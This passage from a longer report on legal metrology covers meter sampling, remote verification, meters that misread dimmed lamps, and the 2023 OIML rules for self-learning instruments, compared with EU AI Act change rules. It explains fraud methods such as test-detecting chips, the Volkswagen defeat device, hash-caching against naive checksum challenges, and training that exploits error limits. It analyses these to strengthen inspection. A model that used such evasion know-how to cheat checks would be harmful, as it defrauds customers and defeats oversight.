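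| Test delivery | Compares the displayed volume with a reference measure | Wear, a wrong calibration factor or false sensor pulses | Errors at other flow rates, or errors that occur only when nobody is testing |

If a device on an unsealed sensor cable added 2% to the pulse count, only the last check, the test delivery, would reveal it. On a 20-litre delivery, the display would read 400 ml too high, which is four times the maximum permissible error.

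A test delivery also doesn't rely on what the dispenser's software reports about itself, but it checks the result only on one day and at a few flow rates.

### Testing a sample of electricity meters

The Netherlands had about 8.3 million electricity meters under its national testing scheme in 2020, far too many to test one by one. Meter operators instead test random samples from groups of similar meters, and whether a group may stay in use depends on the results.

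OIML's *Surveillance of utility meters in service on the basis of sampling inspections* (2017) requires the meters in such a group, or lot, to have the same manufacturer, type, accuracy class and approval number. Their years of production may differ by at most one. These minimum criteria do not include the software version, so a lot could contain meters running different programs unless national rules prevent it. Germany's procedure for software updates normally requires a separate lot for each old version.

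In OIML's example plan, a lot in which 8% of the meters are faulty may have at most a 10% chance of passing. The simplest way to achieve this in a large lot is to test *n* meters and accept the lot only if none fails:

0.92ⁿ ≤ 0.10, so *n* = 28

To get the same assurance at a fault rate of 1%, the authority would have to test 230 meters. OIML calls the choice of plan a "purely political decision", because it determines how much protection consumers get for the cost.

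The Dutch plan also takes into account how large the errors are. Blankvoort (2021), in *Statistische controle kWh-meters*, gives the sample sizes and limits for 2020, including these:

| Meters in the group | Meters tested | Most outliers allowed | Largest acceptable share outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 to 150 | 13 | 2 | 17.5% |
| 501 to 1,200 | 35 | 3 | 13.1% |
| 1,201 to 3,200 | 50 | 3 | 11.6% |
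| 3,201 or more | 70 | 4 | 10.7% |

A statistical test first identifies outliers, meters whose errors differ greatly from the rest. If there are too many outliers, the group fails. Otherwise, the analyst uses the average and spread of the remaining errors to estimate what share of the measurements would lie outside the limits. These limits are ±3% for one common class of single-phase electronic meter.

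Suppose the errors in a large group of meters average +1%, with a standard deviation of 1%. The upper limit of +3% is then two standard deviations above the average, so about 2.3% of the measurements would exceed it, and the group passes. If the average drifts to +2%, about 16% would exceed the limit. The group then fails, and the operators have to remove every meter in the group, including the accurate ones.

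In 2020, the operators supplied 6,346 usable results for 110 groups containing 1,447,425 meters. Three groups of mechanical meters, 11,834 meters in total, failed on accuracy because of outliers. Every group of electronic meters passed. Netbeheer Nederland's *Reglement voor het meterparkbeheer van in gebruik zijnde energiehoeveelheidsmeters voor kleinverbruik aansluitingen* (2024) lists later changes to the rules, including a revised statistical analysis in 2021 and new rules in 2024 for splitting groups.

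Sampling works well for finding wear or a design fault that affects many meters, but it rarely detects tampering in individual homes. If people have tampered with one meter in 1,000, a sample of 70 has only a 7% chance of including one of those meters.

OIML's guide allows only the verification body, or people under its direct supervision, to select and inspect the sample. In the Dutch scheme, each operator draws and tests its own share, a coordinating company checks the results, and a government agency supervises the scheme. This supervision is important because the operators would have to pay to replace a group that failed.

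### Verifying an instrument over a data connection

Remote verification could make some visits unnecessary. An authority's computer connects to the instrument, requests data and compares the answers with reference values. D 31 leaves the details to the committees for each kind of instrument, but for a fuel dispenser its examples could be combined like this:

1. The authority's computer sends a random number. The dispenser signs it with its private key, which confirms which dispenser is answering.
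2. The computer fetches the audit trail and checks it for unexpected changes, especially to the software that sends the data.
3. The computer sends a new random number, called a challenge. The dispenser calculates a checksum of its program and the challenge together.
4. The computer compares the answer with the correct value for the approved program and that challenge.
5. The computer fetches other items, such as the serial number, the software identification and the legally relevant parameters.
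6. The computer stores the date and the authority's identification in the dispenser's protected memory.

The challenge changes each time so that a false program can't reuse an old answer. Without a challenge, the correct checksum would always be the same, and the program could store the approved value and send it whenever the authority asked.

OIML also requires the instrument to calculate the integrity value immediately before sending it. If a dispenser sent a checksum from its last start-up three months ago, the authority would learn only which program the dispenser had then. The challenge makes this rule enforceable, because the dispenser cannot calculate the answer before it receives the random number.

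The order in which the code and the challenge are hashed can matter too. OIML's example describes the program code "concatenated with the challenge", which suggests that the code comes first. Common hash functions such as SHA-256 process a file from beginning to end and keep only a short intermediate result. An attacker could store the intermediate result for the approved program, continue the hash from there with each new challenge, and get the right answer without keeping the program. If the challenge comes first, the instrument has to process the whole program again each time.

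Even then, the challenge alone cannot prove which program is measuring, because a false program could keep a complete copy of the approved one and calculate the answer from it.

Some instruments can test part of their own measurement remotely. A scale might weigh a built-in reference weight, and a flow meter might run a diagnostic to check whether its performance has declined since the last calibration. The authority can also send simulated sensor data to a processing unit and check the result, which tests the calculation but not the sensor.

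OIML allows fully remote verification only if the authority can check every requirement remotely, including correct installation, the hardware seals, the condition of the display and the measurement errors. An ordinary fuel dispenser still needs a visit, because a person has to look for broken seals, a damaged display or devices on the sensor cable, and then dispense fuel into a reference measure. National law may also forbid remote verification altogether.

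### Approved electricity meters that misread dimmed lamps

Leferink, Keyer and Melentjev, writing in IEEE Electromagnetic Compatibility Magazine (2016), investigated complaints from Dutch customers whose bills had risen after they received electronic meters. The researchers connected four three-phase electronic meters in series with an old mechanical one, so the same current flowed through all five. They then switched on a heater, 30 compact fluorescent lamps and 20 LED lamps in various combinations, with and without a dimmer.

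A dimmer of this kind blocks the current at the start of each half-wave of the mains voltage and then switches it on abruptly. One half-wave spans 180°, so at a setting of 135° the current flows only during the last quarter. The meters' readings differed from the mechanical meter's as follows:

| Current sensor | Heater and lamps, no dimming | Heater, dimmer at 45° | Heater, dimmer at 135° | Heater and lamps, dimmer at 135° |
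|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogowski coil (2013 meter) | −3% | −14% | +122% | +265% |
| Rogowski coil (2007 meter) | −3% | −14% | +105% | +276% |
| Current transformer | −3% | −3% | −1% | −4% |
| Hall sensor | −4% | −4% | +2% | −39% |

Further tests with more meters on the ordinary mains supply gave errors between −32% and +582%. The University of Twente, where Leferink works, reported that five of the nine meters in the study read far too high and two about 30% too low. All were certified. The researchers separately tested several single-phase meters and found no excessive errors.

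A Rogowski coil produces a signal that depends on how quickly the current changes, and the meter adds up this signal to reconstruct the current. Hartman and van den Brom (2023) trace the errors to abrupt changes in current that produce a signal too large for the electronics. The electronics cut off the signal's peak, so the reconstructed current is wrong. The meter reads too low if the current rises abruptly before the voltage peaks at 90°, and too high if it rises abruptly after that.

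This also helps explain why the percentages are so large. With an ideal dimmer, a heater uses about 91% of its full power at 45° but only 9% at 135°. For the 2013 meter, an error of −14% at 45° is about 13% of the heater's full power, and an error of +122% at 135° is about 11%. The absolute errors are similar, but the error at 135° is a much larger percentage because the heater uses so little electricity at that setting.

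The mechanical meter was a debatable reference because it may itself measure distorted currents inaccurately. The researchers chose it because customers compare their new bills with the old meter's readings. According to the university, the Dutch metrology institute checked and confirmed the results, and later experiments used more precise reference instruments.

Manufacturers disputed that the tests were realistic. ESMIG, a European smart metering association, argued that the interference far exceeded the EU's emission limits for household equipment and would not occur in any normal home. *Do EMC disturbances affect Smart Meters?* (2017), by the British trade association BEAMA, summarises this reply and adds that no meter in the British smart meter rollout contained a Rogowski coil or a Hall sensor.

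Later measurements weakened ESMIG's argument. Van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, recorded signals from household appliances and at metered connections across Europe, then replayed them to 16 electricity meters. Signals recorded on site also caused errors of several hundred per cent, even in meters that passed the standards of the time.

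University of Twente's *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters* describes a Dutch household that used a steady 250 W or so, mostly for pond pumps. After the residents put a remote-controlled switch behind their television, their electricity meter at times showed them generating up to 430 W, although they had no solar panels or other generator. The switch contained a dimmer, and the researchers reproduced the effect in their laboratory with the same model of meter.

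None of this shows how many customers paid too much. Leferink estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had meters that could be inaccurate, but such a meter misreads only when certain appliances are in use, and some customers would be undercharged.

Test coverage was the safeguard that failed here. The fault was in the approved design, so a meter could have it even with intact seals, approved software and correct parameters. A test requested by a customer would not have found it either, because the standard test used a smooth voltage and a simple load, and the customer had to pay for the test if the meter passed. The Dutch sampling tests in 2020 varied only the current and the power factor (the timing of the current relative to the voltage), so the good results for electronic meters do not rule out this fault.

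Standards bodies had already introduced tests between 2 and 150 kHz in a 2014 standard, after equipment such as solar inverters disturbed some meters. But NPL, Britain's metrology institute, explains that the test equipment used for approvals swept a single tone through these frequencies, whereas a dimmer produces short, steep pulses. The meter in the Dutch home dated from 2017, three years after the standard.

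The IEC (2020), the international standards body for electrical equipment, then expanded a standard for electricity meters to include tests for fast changes in load current and for disturbances between 2 and 150 kHz. According to NMi's *Harmonised Standards for Electricity Meters*, new meters in Europe must meet standards from 2021 and 2022. Hartman and van den Brom reported in November 2023 that Dutch rules required new meters to work correctly with all the test waveforms, while a European task force was still choosing waveforms for a further addition to the standards.

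### Fuel dispensers with altered electronics

Nobody had tampered with the Dutch meters, but in 1998 the Los Angeles County district attorney charged four men with installing altered computer chips in fuel dispensers. Prosecutors said the chips overstated the volume delivered but gave the correct result for purchases of exactly 5 or 10 gallons, the quantities inspectors normally used. Suspicion arose because customers complained that they had paid for more fuel than their tanks could hold.

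In 2017, police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh found that some filling stations had hidden remote-controlled electronic devices in their dispensers. Staff who saw an inspector arrive could switch the devices off, restoring accurate measurement before the test began.

Even a small manipulation is profitable. If a dispenser under-delivers by 5%, a customer who pays for 20 litres loses one litre, ten times the maximum permissible error. An ordinary test delivery would reveal this, so the fraudsters needed a way to make the dispenser deliver accurately during tests.

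Sealing and identification should have been the main defence, but they don't help if a dishonest technician can obtain new seals, or if an added device sits outside the sealed area and alters only the sensor's signal.

Predictable tests made the Los Angeles scheme possible. Reference measures for fuel typically have a narrow neck with a scale around one nominal volume, so inspectors tend to test the same quantity each time. Inspectors could test any quantity if they weighed the fuel and divided by its density. They could also buy fuel in an unmarked car, so that staff would have no reason to switch off a cheating device.

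Inspectors can also check fuel dispensers against stock records. If the dispensers at a station record sales of 10,500 litres but the underground tank has lost only 10,000, the displays may be overstating deliveries by 5%. The owner may falsify the records, but inspectors could compare them with the fuel supplier's invoices.

### Cars that recognised the emissions test

In the Volkswagen case, which comes from vehicle approval, the manufacturer itself supplied the software used to cheat. Laboratories measure a car's exhaust emissions while the car runs on rollers and a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. This makes the test repeatable and lets authorities compare different cars, but it also makes the test conditions easy for the car's software to recognise.

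In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the American limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, when tested on rollers. On the road, one emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally stayed at or below the limit, so neither the equipment nor normal driving could explain the Volkswagens' results.

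The US Environmental Protection Agency described the cause in September 2015. Volkswagen's software detected the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but in normal driving the software reduced their effect, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

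Volkswagen had initially blamed technical faults, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. Californian officials tested updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. In the statement of facts accompanying its 2017 guilty plea, the company admitted that it had also used software updates to make its cars better at detecting emissions tests, by adding the steering wheel's angle as a signal.

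Seals, signatures and audit trails offer little protection against this kind of fraud, because the cheating program is the manufacturer's genuine software. Such a program in a measuring instrument would break OIML's ban on hidden functions, but the ban is hard to enforce.

The safeguard failed because it relied on the assumption that a car behaves on the road as it does in the test. The Los Angeles chips depended on the same assumption, but there somebody altered a design that was not deceptive when it was approved. In both cases, people discovered the discrepancy by observing normal use. In 2017, the European Union began requiring on-road emissions tests for new car types, which made the test conditions more varied and harder for software to recognise.

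### Compliance rates and the missing evidence on fraud

The Dutch reports are unusual in giving comparable figures for several years. From 2017 to 2020, between 1.2% and 2.4% of the tested meters were outside the limits. The share of assessed meters that had to be removed was between 4% and 6% from 2016 to 2018, then fell to about 1% in 2019 and 2020. Each year's tests covered different production years, so the fall does not necessarily mean that meters in general had improved.

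Removal totals can also be misleading. The 33,140 meters due for removal after the 2020 tests included 21,305 that operators had decided to retire before testing. Kiwa Technology (2026), which coordinates the scheme, gives a total of 89,186 for 2025, to be removed by the end of 2028. Without a breakdown by cause, the higher total is weak evidence about accuracy and no evidence of fraud.

The accuracy figures leave out some of the cases most relevant to fraud. In 2020, the coordinator excluded 16 results as unrepresentative, mainly because of missing seals, possible fraud, or faults that prevented a proper measurement. Excluding them is reasonable for judging how well a type of meter ages, but it means a high pass rate cannot show that tampering is rare.

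There is no good published evidence that the software rules of OIML and WELMEC reduce fraud. The rules are a plausible response to known methods of attack, and a sealed memory chip is harder to alter than an unsealed one. But this does not show how many frauds the rules prevent, or whether offenders switch to methods the rules do not cover, such as interfering with the sensor.

The number of detected cases would be a poor measure of fraud even if every authority published it, because it could rise with better audit trails or fall with fewer inspections without any change in the amount of fraud. Authorities could get a more reliable estimate by making unannounced purchases at randomly selected filling stations, especially if they varied the quantity they bought and compared dispensers with and without the newer protection.

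## Certifying an instrument whose software keeps learning

Under the usual update procedures, a manufacturer releases a new version, an examiner assesses it, and every updated instrument then runs the same program. If a fuel dispenser adjusts its own neural network at the filling station, the manufacturer has no such version to submit. OIML added rules for this case to D 31 in 2023. Under these rules, the examiner assesses the learning procedure and one set of weights, and the instrument records every later change.

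### Dynamic modules and snapshots

OIML defines a dynamic module as legally relevant software whose behaviour depends on predefined device-specific parameters that may change during use. "Predefined" means that the manufacturer has to specify in advance which parameters can change. A dynamic module doesn't have to involve AI. A dispenser that corrected its calibration factor every night by a fixed formula would have one. A neural network with the same fixed weights in every dispenser of a type is not a dynamic module, because its weights are type-specific parameters that the manufacturer replaces through an ordinary software update.

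An examiner cannot test something that keeps changing, so the rules also define a snapshot, a record of a dynamic module at one moment. It can include the algorithm's design, the current parameter values and their history. For a neural network, the design includes the weights and the topology (the arrangement of its layers and connections).

OIML treats the changeable parameters as part of the software. This creates a difficulty, because any change to the software requires a new identification, and the certificate must list every approved version. A dispenser that adjusted its weights overnight would be running an unlisted version by morning. OIML's neural network example avoids this by identifying the two parts separately:

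1. The network's topology is fixed, and a version number identifies it together with the rest of the software.
2. The instrument calculates a hash over all the weights in a predefined order. The order matters because the same weights in a different order would give a different hash.
3. Whenever the weights change, the instrument calculates a new hash and records it in the audit trail.
4. The instrument keeps the matching file of weights for as long as national law requires. If it has too little memory, the file can go into external storage.
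5. The file that matches any given hash is available on request.

An inspector can compare the version number with the certificate as usual. The certificate cannot contain the hashes of later weights, because those weights did not exist when the notified body issued it. The inspector can check those hashes only against a log that the instrument itself has written. OIML offers this design for the normal risk level but no equivalent for the raised level.

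### What the manufacturer has to provide

For type evaluation, the manufacturer must describe the algorithm in detail, including the learning facility (the part of the software that changes the parameters). The manufacturer must also describe the training process and the datasets used. OIML expects this description to be good enough for the examiner to assess whether the algorithm complies with the rules for that kind of instrument.

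The manufacturer must also describe how to check that instruments in use still conform to the approved type after their parameters have changed. This is probably the most important duty, because the original examination provides little evidence about parameters learned later. OIML doesn't prescribe a method, so one manufacturer might propose regular test deliveries and another an automatic self-test.

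Anyone with an interest in a measurement result must be able to learn that a dynamic module helped produce it. The instrument can show this with a short statement or a symbol, and it must also mark the stored and transmitted data. A motorist can do little with a symbol on a fuel receipt, but in a dispute it would prompt the examiner to ask for the model weights the dispenser was using that day.

Learning can also interfere with a measurement in progress. Training takes processor time, and a busy processor may miss pulses from the flow sensor. If the weights changed halfway through a delivery, no single weight file would reproduce the result. The manufacturer must therefore explain the priority of learning relative to measuring. The committees for each kind of instrument may also require that learning not affect the measuring functions. A dispenser could comply by training at night and activating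 new weights only between deliveries.

### Thiel's three routes

Thiel distinguishes three routes for learning in a measuring instrument, depending on what the learning changes:

| What changes | What the manufacturer has to do | Example in a fuel dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| Device-specific parameters | Document the changes and provide evidence of them; no new certificate or verification if the instrument's functions stay the same | The dispenser adapts a correction to its own flow sensor |
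| Type-specific parameters or the model's structure | Obtain a new certification and distribute a software update | The manufacturer adds a layer to the network |
| AI outside the legally relevant software | Separate it so that it cannot influence the measurement | A model predicts when the pump will need maintenance |

The MID does not cover learning that changes type-specific parameters in a single instrument during use. According to Thiel, such a change must go through the software update process. The first route resembles how the EU AI Act treats changes that a provider has determined in advance.

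Thiel justifies the first route by comparing it to recalibration, which some instruments carry out daily without a new verification. The comparison is weaker for a neural network. A simple dispenser calculates volume as V = k × N, where N is the number of pulses and k is the calibration factor. If k rises by 1%, every delivery reads 1% higher, so a test at any flow rate will reveal the change. A change in a network's weights could raise the result by 1% at 10 litres per minute but leave it unchanged at 40, so an inspector who tested only at 40 would miss it.

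The distinction between parameters and structure is also easy to get around. A manufacturer could submit an unnecessarily large network for approval, with the weights of many connections set to zero. Learning could later make those weights nonzero. This would have much the same effect as enlarging the network, but only device-specific parameters would have changed.

OIML's publications are inconsistent about how to classify a deep-learning model's weights. OIML's *Fundamental vocabulary in artificial intelligence and machine learning* calls them type-specific parameters, but it also repeats the definition of a dynamic module, whose changeable parameters are device-specific. One way to reconcile the two is to treat weights as type-specific while they are the same in every instrument, and as device-specific if each instrument learns separately. The vocabulary doesn't make this distinction.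 The classification determines whether a manufacturer needs a log entry or a new certificate when learning changes an instrument's weights.

### Drift after the examination

OIML acknowledges that functional tests and static analysis of the code can examine only a snapshot of a dynamic module. It advises examiners to test even that snapshot under different circumstances. It also warns that dynamic modules may undermine the usual practice of testing an instrument at a few points and inferring how it performs between them.

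Suppose the examiner tests a dispenser whose software has weights w₀. After t days of learning, the software has weights wₜ, and a customer pays for the volume f(x; wₜ) instead of f(x; w₀). The examiner's results are good evidence about that customer's delivery only if the two volumes are close.

D 31 sets no limit on how much they may differ. The maximum permissible error still applies, but two years might pass before an official checks the instrument. Suppose a dispenser starts with no error and learning raises its reading by 0.002% of the true volume each day. On a 20-litre delivery, that is 0.4 ml a day, too little for an inspector to measure. The dispenser reaches the 0.5% limit after 250 days. After two years it over-reads by 1.46%, or 292 ml on 20 litres, even though it has logged every change correctly.

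Faulty training data could cause such a drift. The true volume of each delivery from a fuel dispenser isn't available as training data, so the network has to be trained on a substitute, such as the falling level in the underground tank. Suppose customers receive 10,000 litres while the tank loses 10,050 because of evaporation or a small leak. A network trained to match the tank figure will over-read by 0.5%, and the customers will pay for the lost fuel.

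The rules also treat similar changes differently depending on how they come about. A manufacturer that raises the reading by 0.1% by installing a new calibration factor needs a verified update, but a log entry may be enough when the learning facility raises it by the same amount. OIML notes that national law may require a new verification after any change to a legally relevant parameter. However, it has the instrument log the learning facility as the source of a change so that countries can allow learning without a new verification.

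This difference is partly justified, because the examiner has assessed the learning facility in advance. That assessment is a good reason to exempt learning from reverification if the examiner could also establish how far learning can shift the result. A description of the training process alone is not enough to establish this.

A manufacturer could program the dispenser to test new weights before activating them. The dispenser would run a fixed set of stored sensor signals through both the new weights and the approved ones, and reject the new weights if any result differed by more than, say, 0.1%. The comparison has to be with the approved weights, because small changes could still accumulate if each day's weights were compared only with the previous day's. Germany's sample tests for software updates similarly limit how far an update may shift an instrument's error.

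Such a limit would also block some useful learning. If a worn sensor lost 0.3% of its pulses, the dispenser would need a correction of about 0.3%, which the limit would not allow. A technician would have to recalibrate or repair it. The self-test could not detect the worn sensor, because it checks only the calculation.

### How training can exploit the permissible error

Training adjusts the weights to minimise or maximise some quantity, and the choice of that quantity determines where the errors settle. Suppose somebody trained a dispenser to maximise the station's revenue while staying within the legal limit. With a unit price p, a true volume V and a relative error e, the training would solve this problem:

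maximise p × V × (1 + e), where −0.5% ≤ e ≤ +0.5%

Revenue rises with e, so the solution is always e = +0.5%. Each delivery would be within the maximum permissible error, but every customer would pay 0.5% too much.

A bias can also arise without any intention to cheat. Developers might penalise under-reading twice as heavily as over-reading, perhaps because station owners complain more often than motorists. Training then tends to produce a dispenser that over-reads in two thirds of deliveries and under-reads in one third. If the random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2%, this shifts the average error by 0.43 × 0.2%, or about +0.09%. A station that sells 10,000 litres a day would charge for about 9 litres each day that it did not deliver.

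Even a penalty that treats both parties equally can leave an error uncorrected if it applies only outside the legal limits. A dispenser that over-reads by 0.4% would incur no penalty, so training would not push the error back towards zero.

Thiel points out that the MID's ban on systematically exploiting the error limits also applies to machine learning, and expects conformity assessment to detect methods that violate it. An examiner may well notice a biased penalty if the manufacturer has documented it. But a bias that develops later will not be in the snapshot, and the examiner may not foresee it from the training description.

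Inspectors would also find it hard to detect a shared bias from a single dispenser, because an error of +0.2% could be normal variation. Averaging the errors of many dispensers makes the bias easier to detect. If the errors of individual dispensers vary with a standard deviation of 0.2%, the average of 25 randomly chosen dispensers has a standard error of 0.2% ÷ √25 = 0.04%. An average error of +0.2% would be five times the standard error, which is strong evidence of a shared bias, as long as the inspectors' reference measures are not biased. For this, authorities have to record the size and direction of each error, not just whether the dispenser passed.

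### Two years of daily learning

Suppose a dispenser's network has 250,000 weights of 4 bytes each, so a complete weight file takes up 1 MB. If the dispenser changes its weights every night and an official returns after two years, the audit trail will contain 730 new hashes. The matching weight files will take up 730 MB, while the log entries, at 100 bytes each, will take up only 73 KB.

Hashes save a lot of space in the log. OIML's general rule for parameter changes requires logging the old and new values, which would take 2 MB per entry if every weight changed, or almost 1.5 GB over the two years. For a fleet of 10,000 dispensers, the weight files would total 7.3 terabytes, which is manageable on a server. If each dispenser learned after every delivery and made 200 deliveries a day, it would produce 146,000 files, or 146 GB, in the same period.

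The inspector can use these records to answer some questions but not others:

| Question | What the inspector can establish |
|---|---|
| Is the dispenser using the weights in the latest log entry? | Yes, by recalculating the hash |
| Which weights was it using on a particular day? | Yes, from the log and the matching file |
| Is a weight file missing or altered? | Yes, because no file will match the logged hash |
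| How much did the measurement results change? | Only by running test signals through the weight files |
| Did the approved learning process produce these weights? | Only by repeating the training with the same data |
| Does the dispenser measure accurately today? | Only with test deliveries |

The first three answers also depend on the logging software being genuine. Nobody can tell from the hashes how large a change was. Changing the last digit of a single weight produces a completely different hash, and so does a change that makes the dispenser over-read by 5%.

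The weight files are much more informative. An inspector could load each of the 730 files into a copy of the approved program and run the same 1,000 recorded sensor signals through it. For a network of this size, an ordinary laptop could finish the 730,000 calculations in minutes. A graph of the results would show whether the readings had drifted gradually or jumped on a particular night.

The authority would need suitable test signals for this. OIML says national authorities may want to develop their own datasets for testing instruments in the field, particularly those with dynamic modules. It describes these datasets as proprietary, and there is good reason to keep them secret, because a manufacturer that knew the signals could train the network to perform well on them, much as the altered chips in Los Angeles gave correct results for the inspectors' usual quantities. Testing a copy of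 the program also prevents the dispenser from learning from the test.

However, signals from another dispenser may be misleading, because the software's weights have adapted to one sensor. Recordings from the same dispenser's last verification would be better, since the official measured the true volumes then. OIML leaves it to the committees to decide which measurement data an instrument must store.

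Establishing where the weights came from would be harder. An entry in the log may list the learning facility as the source of a change, but a false program could write the same entry. To check the entry, an examiner would have to repeat the training with the same field data and any random numbers the training used. The manufacturer must describe the training data for type evaluation, but D 31 does not require the instrument to keep the data it later learns from.

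Frequent learning can also fill up the audit trail. A log with room for 1,000 entries would be full in less than three years if the dispenser learned every night, or in five days if it learned after each of 200 deliveries a day. New learning events could then overwrite the record of a manual change to the calibration factor, or the dispenser could have to stop learning because the log is full. A manufacturer could avoid both problems by reserving separate space for learning events.

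### Proposed uses and current rules

OIML wrote these rules while AI was still rare in measuring instruments. According to Thiel, conventional sensors are already much more accurate than the law requires, so a manufacturer gains little by using machine learning to reduce a dispenser's error further. It might instead use learned corrections to make a cheaper sensor accurate enough. Thiel also suggests these corrections could make standard instruments suitable for demanding work in industries such as pharmaceuticals.

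Other proposals use AI to support the authorities. Models could, for example, help notified bodies examine operating system configurations or look for unusual measurement data. In Germany, smart meter gateways have begun to log possible measurement failures for a person to assess. These applications do not require an instrument to change its own measuring algorithm.

*Assessing the Viability of On-Device Language Models in Legally Controlled Measuring Instruments* (Moni, Peters and colleagues, 2025) considers putting small language models into measuring instruments. Most language models in legal metrology run on servers and need a continuous connection. A model inside a meter could check compliance in real time, answer questions in ordinary language and produce legally admissible documents. The paper proposes a system design and discusses how to make the models small and energy-efficient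 enough to run on an instrument.

A language model that only explained a customer's bill could probably stay outside the legally relevant software. A model that produced legally admissible documents containing measurement results would be harder to keep outside it. A wrong number in such a document could mislead a customer or a court even if the meter had measured correctly.

OIML's *Guidance on AI and legal metrology* (2026) covers AI both in measurement and in the work of authorities and notified bodies. A subgroup of OIML's Digitalization Task Group maintains it to give people in the field a starting point, with terminology, standards and literature, and to encourage training and cooperation. The accompanying vocabulary states that knowing a model's weights is not enough to assess how it will perform in complex situations.

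OIML is already revising D 31 again. According to OIML's *Revision of D 31:2023* (2023), the project group had decided to finish the 2023 edition quickly to make guidance on new technologies available. Austria, Germany, Brazil and the United States then wanted to start another revision immediately. The proposal concentrates on making the document easier to use. It does not mention dynamic modules, but it includes the question of what to do when an audit trail is full, which matters a great deal for instruments that log every learning step. OIML posted the latest draft on 19 October 2026, with a deadline of 9 November.

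Thiel expected WELMEC to adopt the new requirements soon, but the 2026 guides do so only in part. An informative annex to WELMEC's introductory guide repeats the duty to tell interested parties about dynamic modules and to include this information with the measurement results. It also names the learning facility as an example of a source the audit trail should record. It leaves out the duties to describe the training data and to provide a way to validate instruments in use. The annex is meant to help the working groups for particular instruments write their own rules.

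The main guide does not define dynamic modules, but WELMEC's core requirement R2 still applies to them. A dispenser whose software learned every night would need explicit permission for those parameter changes. Without it, the dispenser would have to switch off its indications and could not be used for sales the next morning.

The contents list of WELMEC's collection of ready-made solutions has no entry for dynamic modules or machine learning. A manufacturer could use the general solution for audit trails to log the changes. It would probably have to design its own protections specific to the learning process, such as a way to prevent someone from feeding in false training data, and justify them with a risk assessment.

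## How AI, medical device and vehicle rules treat changes to an approved system

Under OIML's rules for dynamic modules, a learning instrument can change the weights of its own model while its approval remains valid. European AI law, American medical device law and international vehicle rules also allow some changes under an existing approval. They differ in how precisely the manufacturer must describe a change beforehand and in who checks the result.

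### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its most detailed requirements on high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under one of the product laws in Annex I. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or protecting the water supply.

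The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. A substantial modification makes a new assessment necessary. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters its intended purpose.

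Suppose a water company uses an AI model that interprets pressure readings and warns of burst pipes. The provider does an unplanned retraining, after which the share of bursts the model detects falls from 98% to 90%, below the accuracy stated in the instructions. The retraining is very probably a substantial modification. Correcting a spelling mistake in the warning message is also unplanned, but it doesn't affect compliance.

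Many retraining runs would be harder to classify. The new model might still detect 98% of bursts but miss different ones than the old model did. The Act sets no numerical limit for such cases, whereas Germany's sample tests for instrument updates use one.

Article 43(4) contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the initial assessment must also have covered them. The provider of the burst detector could specify that the model retrains every month on readings from its own site, and that new weights take effect only if they detect at least 97% of the bursts in a fixed test set. If a retraining run reached only 96%, the provider could not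 use the exemption for those weights.

The exemption suits continuous learning better than retraining in batches. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't obviously cover training new weights in a laboratory twice a year. A provider that does this can still argue that its releases aren't substantial modifications because it planned them in the initial assessment, but the definition doesn't specify how detailed that plan has to be.

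For most uses in Annex III of the AI Act, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices. The company that plans the changes may therefore be the only one to judge whether its own limits are strict enough, whereas a notified body would have to judge this for a learning fuel dispenser.

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider, much as an importer that modifies a measuring instrument can take on the manufacturer's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires the original provider to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk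 one.

### Records, guidance and new dates

Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include a detailed description of predetermined changes and of the technical means that keep the system compliant. The provider must also describe relevant changes it makes later, and keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat above the usual size limit, may now supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission must design this form, and the design will affect how precisely smaller companies must describe future changes.

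A high-risk system must also record events automatically, partly to help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, but a fuel dispenser's audit trail must cover the whole period between two inspections, which may be two years. The Act doesn't expressly require a log to identify the weights in use, so the burst detector could record every alarm without recording which version of the model raised it.

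Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later inputs. Suppose repair crews dig only where the burst detector raises an alarm, and the provider trains the model on their reports. The model then never learns from the bursts it missed, and its measured accuracy may rise while its real accuracy falls.

Providers still have little official help in applying these rules. *Article 96*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to develop guidelines on substantial modification, but the draft guidelines of May 2026 cover classification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management.

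The missing standards were one reason for the 2026 amendment, which postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amendment did not change the definition of substantial modification or Article 43(4).

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling others as long as the design stays the same. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

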